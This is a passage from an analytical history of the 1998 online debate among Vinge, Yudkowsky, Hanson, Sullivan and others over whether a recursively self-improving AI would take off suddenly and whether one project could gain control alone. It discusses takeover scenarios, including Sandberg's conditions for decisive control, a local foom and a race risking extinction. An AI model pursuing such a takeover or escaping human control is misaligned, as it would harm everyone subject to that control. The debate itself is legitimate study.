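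Yudkowsky took up this difference ten years later, when another critic, Tim Tyler, made the same point about chip engineers using computers. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined Intel's engineers working with ten-year-old computers, or with computers from ten years in the future. He guessed, while admitting that he didn't work at Intel, that doublings would take perhaps 19 or 17 months instead of 18, so the existing feedback was weak. A commenter objected, much as Sullivan had, that nobody could simulate a modern chip on hardware from 1998. Yudkowsky answered that Intel could link many old machines together.

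If the guess is right, past exponential growth is weak evidence of what strong feedback would do. Yudkowsky then imagined the engineers running as software on the chips they design. Chips six doublings ahead would make this whole civilisation run 64 times faster, and if Moore's Law continued, computing power would again go to infinity in a finite time. To get this result, he also assumed that the engineers' robots and sensors speed up with them, which removes any fixed delay. He called the scenario unrealistic and noted that if sensors and manipulators were the limit, the pace would depend on how fast they improved.

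### Returns on reinvested intelligence

By 2013, Yudkowsky presented the strength of the feedback as an open problem. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), he asked how much further improvement an AI gets when it invests its intelligence in larger, faster or better-designed minds. He borrowed k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons each neutron in a reactor leads to. If k is below 1, self-improvement fizzles out. If k is slightly above 1, self-improvement resembles the steady growth of the world economy, a view he roughly attributed to Hanson. If k is well above 1 and the returns come quickly, the AI far surpasses everyone else.

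Yudkowsky's example was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Its multiplication factor, k, was 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled only every two minutes because the reaction depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that arrive late. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the doubling time would have been a tenth of a second, but the growth would still have been exponential. Yudkowsky did not offer this as evidence about AI, but it shows how a small, slow part of a process can limit the speed of the whole.

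Yudkowsky cited human evolution as evidence for large returns. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so he inferred that better brains had not become drastically harder to produce. He called this summary "incredibly oversimplified". He also argued that people had never been able to reinvest the proceeds of inventions such as agriculture and science in faster neurons or larger brains, as an AI could. This second argument is a more direct answer to Sullivan, since paper and chips had not changed the brain itself.

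In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad says he thinks such arguments fall far short of what the claim needs. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, he points out, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, so defenders of an intelligence explosion usually assume faster growth. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad asks for strong evidence that such growth would last, because fast growth often slows down. A well-known 1960 model extrapolated world population growth to infinity in 2026.

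He also argues that good ideas become harder to find. His figures for Moore's Law provide some of what Hanson asked for in 1998. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to keep chips improving at the same pace grew eighteenfold. Adding researchers did not shorten the doubling time because the problems became harder as fast as the research effort grew.

This refutes the simplest version of Yudkowsky's scenario, but it doesn't rule out explosive growth. An eighteenfold rise over 43 years means that each two-year doubling took about 14% more research than the one before. If AI did all the research and its effort doubled whenever computers did, effort would grow much faster than difficulty, so each doubling would take about 57% as long as the last. The doublings would then end after less than five years instead of four. This rough calculation assumes that difficulty keeps rising at the same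 rate and that a doubling requires only research effort. If factories and experiments still take their usual time, growth becomes exponential again. Thorstad's figures therefore make the fixed delay more important to the sceptical case, since harder ideas alone might not prevent explosive growth.

### Telling the two kinds of growth apart

Evidence that AI speeds up AI research would not be enough to decide between Sullivan and Yudkowsky. A laboratory that permanently doubles its research speed has gained a constant speedup, and its growth is explosive only if each new model increases that speedup further.

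A shrinking doubling time could mislead observers at first. In the example with the 6-month delay, the second doubling takes 15 months instead of 24 and the third takes 10.5, so growth looks explosive. Only later doublings would show whether the times were levelling off or still heading towards zero.

The gain would also depend on which part of the work had become faster. Suppose writing code is a third of the work behind a new program, and testing and everything else take as long as before. Even instant coding would then raise the number of finished programs by only 50%.

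## Would the change be sudden, and could one project make it alone?

Whether people would experience the change as sudden depends on how fast an AI's abilities grow, what people are used to, and whether they are taking part. In September 1998, Sullivan made arguments based on the last two factors.

### Firms and markets as superhuman minds

On 13 September Sullivan posted "Singularity: been there, done that", which appears in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*. He argued that superhuman intelligence already existed, in the form of companies and markets. He started from *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in which civilisations in a region called the High Beyond make devices that civilisations in lower regions cannot make even when they understand them. Sullivan thought the West had much the same advantage over the rest of the world. In his view, its people were no cleverer, but literacy,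 reliable contracts, secure property and a working price system let them organise projects "exceeding anyone's grasp".

These organisations could also form and dissolve quickly. In the Second World War the market turned into a huge war machine, most of which later broke up into civilian firms. Another vast organisation formed to reach the Moon and dissolved when nobody could sustain it. Sullivan had heard that no single person fully understood a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. He wrote that a chief executive has an ordinary human mind but makes decisions that rest on superhuman amounts of earlier work.

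He thought direct links between brains might change what it means to be human for individuals. Above that level, he expected cheaper training and perhaps more honesty, but "exactly the same" type of process as the West already had. He doubted that linked minds would be much saner than companies, since single human minds also make mistakes and contradict themselves. In terms of superhuman beings and their accomplishments, he thought the Singularity had already happened or was under way.

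Hanson replied the next day that this was the right way to think about the subject. In a market, "smarter" creatures are those whose labour commands a higher price. A Singularity would then mean that investment in computer labour pays for itself so quickly that the whole economy grows very fast. To find this convincing, Hanson wanted an analysis that started from actual returns on computer hardware and software and identified what would change to make growth so much faster.

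The argument seems to conflict with Sullivan's earlier view that a broad-minded human with enough time could understand anything a Power did, because he now described superintelligences that make things "our minds aren't big enough to grasp". He can keep both claims if learning a 747's parts one after another over many years counts as understanding the plane.

Vinge also took the corporation as a model for superhuman minds, but he came to a different conclusion. In an essay attached to his replies to the commentators, he imagined a worldwide network with billions of nodes, many of them superhuman, that would merge to work on very complex problems and split up again for smaller tasks. This organisation resembles Sullivan's market, but most of its important members are no longer people. Sullivan's comparison is weakest on this point. The 100,000 employees of a company together know far more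 than any one of them, but they can't think together faster than they can read, talk and hold meetings. The history of companies is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if the employees ran at the speed of computers.

Vinge expected an abrupt change because people were building devices that could run simulations faster than brains can. He found it plausible that the resulting speedup would look vertical compared with the human era. Hanson objected that progress had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years without any change in the speed of brains, and that a century of much faster computing machinery had hardly accelerated it further. The programmer Hal Finney answered that the world might still have too little computing power to make a difference. That is possible, but it leaves the size of the eventual effect unknown.

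### People at the front of progress

In his essay for *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 1998), Sullivan made his largest concession about speed, that minds a thousand times faster than ours might "swamp us all". He suspected that such a "practical singularity" was largely a matter of perspective. Progress bewilders anyone who stands still and watches it, such as isolated hunter-gatherers who meet an industrial society, or a person who feels swamped by the twentieth century.

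But some people cause the changes, or follow them eagerly and keep revising their picture of the world. Sullivan found it "unsupported and implausible" that even these people could not follow a Singularity as it happened. He thought the rest of humanity could keep up too, though perhaps only with far better schooling. He had learned algebra at ten and calculus at thirteen without feeling especially gifted, and remembered with horror how often his school had repeated addition.

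This is a good argument against a Singularity that surprises everyone because everyone was looking elsewhere, but a much weaker one against the fast minds he concedes. A mind running at a thousand times human speed would do about eleven months of thinking while a researcher slept for eight hours. People might keep up by reading summaries, as scientists do with fields other than their own, but they would depend on the fast minds to write the summaries and decide what to leave out.

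People could also keep up by changing themselves. Sullivan briefly considered the reply that those at the front might *be* the Singularity, and Vinge came close to accepting it. On 19 September Vinge agreed that someone who became greater than human would see a receding horizon and might take the change in stride. He still preferred "Singularity" because he expected a change as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. He observed that an embryo grows into a child, but it would be odd to call the child an enhanced embryo. If people can follow a takeoff only by becoming something very different, Sullivan's claim is true in a sense, but it offers little comfort to people who want to stay human.

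Finney also expected trouble from those who stayed behind. New ideas might leave the laboratories far faster than society could absorb them, with some people pushing ahead, others hanging back and still others trying to hold everything together. He called this "social shear". Hanson replied that there had always been more ideas than anyone could put into practice, and that economic growth had long been limited by how fast people could absorb change. On Hanson's account, slow adoption would restrain a takeoff. But slow adoption restrains only activities that need people's cooperation, and an AI that rewrites its own code needs very little of it.

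### Sudden events and complexity

The argument over precedents peaked on 25 September, when Yudkowsky (1998), in *Professional intuitions*, rejected every simple model of the future, including his own. He said that anyone who wanted to know what nanotechnology could do should ask Eric Drexler, the engineer best known for proposing machines that build products molecule by molecule, and "not extrapolate from the rise of agriculture".

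Yudkowsky's timetable depended on nanotechnology, because molecular machines might spare an AI most of the delay of waiting for ordinary factories to build better hardware. A week earlier, he had written that Drexler assured him of "the existence of fast infrastructures", and that he could reassure Drexler about programming them. Each expert would vouch for his own field, but Yudkowsky knew of nobody who understood enough to project the whole curve.

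Hanson thought it better to evaluate Drexler's arguments than to ask Drexler, who might be biased. Yudkowsky said he had done that. He had read the book and found nothing he knew to be false, but he lacked the intuitions that come from years in a field, so he had "no choice but to trust" Drexler's conclusions. An amateur can reasonably treat an expert this way, but trusting Drexler could not establish that change would be as fast as Yudkowsky's argument needed. Hanson had already remarked on 16 September that, as far as he knew, Drexler had never publicly defended his opinions about how soon nanotechnology would come or how fast the world would then change. Molecular machines might take decades to develop even if they run very quickly once they exist.

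Sullivan had not read Drexler's *Nanosystems*. He wrote that most chemists he knew laughed at its ideas, so he defaulted to "a neutral state". Two members objected. Dan Clemmensen had looked for critical analyses of the book and found no refutation of anything in it, and Hara Ra pointed out that reaction chemists do not use the methods needed to build the machines it describes. Neither addressed how long the work would take.

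Yudkowsky also argued that no precedent could fit. Hanson had listed familiar ways that things become more intelligent: children go to school, companies adapt to their markets, and AI programs improve as researchers work on them. Yudkowsky responded with the Big Bang, supernovas and a crashing computer that loses its whole memory at once. He said the universe is full of sudden, violent events, but people have no intuitions about them because human life can't survive nearby. In his view, a Singularity at any time in the past would have destroyed life as we know it, so nobody alive could expect to find an analogy. He imagined the inhabitants of a planet falling into the Sun, who reason that they have seen ice melt and water evaporate but have never seen a planet vaporise.

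This defence works because, if a past takeoff would have left no human observers, the fact that humans have never observed one is only weak evidence against it. But the defence gives no reason to expect a takeoff. Hanson answered that big sudden events are unusual enough that people need a concrete argument before they believe a supernova is about to hit them. The people on the falling planet would have such an argument, since a simple record of rising temperatures would get everyone's attention.

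That evening, Sullivan also objected that the sudden events on Yudkowsky's list were "big, simple, destructive phenomena". A Singularity might destroy things as a side effect, but it was supposed to be a sudden *increase* in complexity, which he found implausible. The only possible precedents he could think of were crystallisation, which he doubted was a valid comparison, and the spread of bacteria through the early oceans. Nobody knew for certain what had happened in the oceans, and self-replicating things were appearing on a dead planet for the first time.

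He also proposed judging suddenness from the viewpoint of the level just below. It would be unfair to judge the Industrial Revolution by its effect on dogs or rocks, or a Singularity by how it would look to New Guinea highlanders who had never met outsiders. The rise of *Homo sapiens* was a blip in geological time, but African and Eurasian animals had been able to cope with it, at least until humans reached "the next level or two". By this rule, Yudkowsky was claiming that self-improving AIs would seem discontinuous to literate people organised in companies. "Robin and I say 'Yeah, right,'" Sullivan wrote. He said a fair analogy would have to be something that had destroyed life as it knew it while increasing complexity.

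Sullivan was right that supernovas are bad examples, since a structure is usually much easier to wreck than to build. His generalisation is less secure, because complexity may take a long time to develop and then spread very fast, as he suspected bacteria had done. Copying software takes almost no effort, so a program that took ten years to write can run on a million computers the next day. His animal example is also selective. Many of the large animals of Australia and the Americas disappeared in the millennia after people arrived, although researchers still disagree about how much climate contributed. But those extinctions took many generations, so they are not a precedent for a takeoff lasting days.

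Yudkowsky answered on 26 September that "one man's sudden jump is another man's slow rise", and that he and the sceptics were increasingly debating timescales. He wrote that a computer chip of the day ran about a million times faster than neurons, a speed at which a year of thought would take thirty seconds. But the chip had only about a billionth of the brain's capacity, which would stretch thirty seconds of thought to a millennium. He argued that an AI might experience its progress as slow and steady, but that to humans it would almost certainly look like "a flat line or a vertical rise". John Clark had made a similar point earlier that month, that electronic successors would look back on the Singularity as slow and deliberate.

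This reply meets Sullivan's rule if the observers just below the new level are literate humans, since to them a century of AI progress in an hour would be sudden. But Yudkowsky skipped the range between his two extremes. An AI that goes from a thousandth of human speed to a thousand times human speed must double its speed about twenty times. At one doubling every two years, that takes forty years, during which people would see neither a flat line nor a vertical one. The change would be sudden only if the doublings came much closer together, so the claim depends on the strength of the feedback.

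Yudkowsky then took the viewpoint of someone watching the whole universe. He argued that only dead matter and superintelligence are stable, because unintelligent life dies with its star, and mortal intelligence either destroys itself or becomes a Singularity. Such an observer would occasionally see clumps of matter "flash into Singularities". At that scale, the Industrial Revolution and all of human history would be flashes too. Sullivan had proposed his rule to exclude this kind of comparison.

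### How the discussion ended

The organised discussion had ended five days before this exchange. Vinge ranked his scenarios on 16 September, an exercise he called "really foolish". He put first a very hard takeoff "with fine-grained distribution", meaning that the intelligence would be spread across many linked systems. No Singularity at all came second. Intelligence amplification, in which technology enhances human minds, tied for third with "Metaman", the idea that people and their machines are merging into a global superorganism.

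Metaman is close to what Sullivan had described three days earlier. Vinge expected it to involve a very gentle takeoff, and recalled a man at a 1982 AI conference who thought this version had happened centuries ago. Vinge therefore took Sullivan's kind of Singularity seriously but considered a sudden one more likely. He gave no argument for this ranking, and his direct reply to Sullivan's comment had not mentioned speed. Elsewhere he wrote that he expected a superfast transition but hoped for a slow one, which would be much safer.

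Hanson replied half an hour later, "O.K. Uncle," and complained that Vinge would not elaborate on or defend his dramatic opinions about how soon superhumans would arrive and how fast things would then change.

On 18 September Yudkowsky posted a parody in the style of the King James Bible. In it, the Singularity reveals itself to a mathematician, a nanotechnologist, an economist and others, and each sees it "as if he himself had invented it". Hanson, the economist, declares that it must proceed at a rapid but knowable pace, like all other revolutions. Yudkowsky, "because he loved intelligence", exalts the Singularity above all else. Each participant trusts his own field most and has only an amateur's grasp of the others, and in the last verse they are still debating. Mitchell Porter, another commentator, then said he had settled the outstanding questions by flipping a coin.

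Sullivan's post of 25 September is his last known contribution to the argument that year, and he does not seem to have answered Yudkowsky's reply. He was still writing to Extropians on 4 May 2001, when Leitl suggested that people were too stupid to design an AI cleanly and that this might be an intrinsic limit. Sullivan answered "At the moment," but was not inclined to think the limit inherent until people knew much more about the human brain. His answer fits his confidence in human understanding but does not directly address the speed of a takeoff. No post by him has turned up on SL4.

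### Could one project do it alone?

In Vinge's favourite scenario, intelligence spreads through a vast network whose parts keep merging and splitting, so the whole world could change very quickly without any one laboratory pulling ahead. Sullivan's account of the West describes the opposite case, a large lead that was not sudden. It lasted for generations because other regions could not easily copy the West's institutions, even when they understood its products.

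Sullivan wrote very little else about locality. He wrote that fast minds might "swamp us all", but not whether they would belong to one project or to thousands. He expected most of humanity to be able to come along. That would be hard if one system controlled everything, but he never explained what would stop such a system.

Anders Sandberg treated the question in much more detail in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*. He argued that differences between groups grow if technology builds on itself faster than it spreads, but that trade, publication and imitation help it spread. For example, mobile phones were a toy of the Swedish rich in the 1980s, and within about a decade a sizeable share of Swedes had one. As knowledge grows, more specialists are also needed, so a small group finds it hard to get far ahead in everything. Sandberg guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing indefinitely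 was somewhere between a small nation and the entire world economy in size.

Sandberg also listed what a technology would need to give its first owner control over everyone else. It would have to be impossible to stop or hide from. The owner would have to be far enough ahead to detect and prevent every competing project, and willing to act despite desperate counterattacks. Nuclear weapons had not met these conditions for the United States. He thought superintelligent AI was unlikely to meet them either, because rival groups and early prototypes would exist before it did.

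His estimate of the smallest group assumes that specialists are people. An AI might train copies of itself in different fields and so have as many specialists as a small nation. Sandberg acknowledged that he had assumed little about enhanced intelligence, which could speed up growth and the spread of technology. The novelist and physicist Gregory Benford doubted that any minority could break away completely, because it would still depend on everyone else for its physical needs. Vinge replied that such beings would probably soon have their own infrastructure.

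Yudkowsky's case for a local takeoff rested largely on speed, since a rival cannot copy a breakthrough that is over in a fraction of a second. But he found it only "very slightly plausible" that one group of people would get advanced nanotechnology far ahead of everyone else and take control of the material world, because he did not think nanotechnology would be easy enough to program. He also doubted that humanity could enhance itself at the same pace, since somebody would cheat. Vinge worried about a race between two states, each convinced that the first to reach superintelligence would win for good. He thought both would take very big chances in the final hours, and that the result might be "a real extinction event".

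Locality became the main issue when Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in 2008, on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. The two now agreed that machine intelligence would have an enormous impact. Hanson thought their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-built AI would go suddenly, without warning, from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put that chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Hanson expected useful improvements to be numerous and to spread between projects through trade and imitation, as they do between firms. Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights to matter more. He also thought that AIs with different designs would find it hard to use each other's improvements, so a system that improved itself could keep most of the gain.

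A close race between the leading projects would fit Hanson's view, but it would not refute Yudkowsky's. In 1998 Yudkowsky expected a bottleneck followed by "a sharp snap upwards", and several projects could be level until one of them passed the bottleneck. The smaller the gap between projects, the faster a local takeoff would have to be. If rivals were a year behind, a project could outpace them all with a takeoff lasting several months, but if they were only weeks behind, its takeoff would have to finish within weeks.
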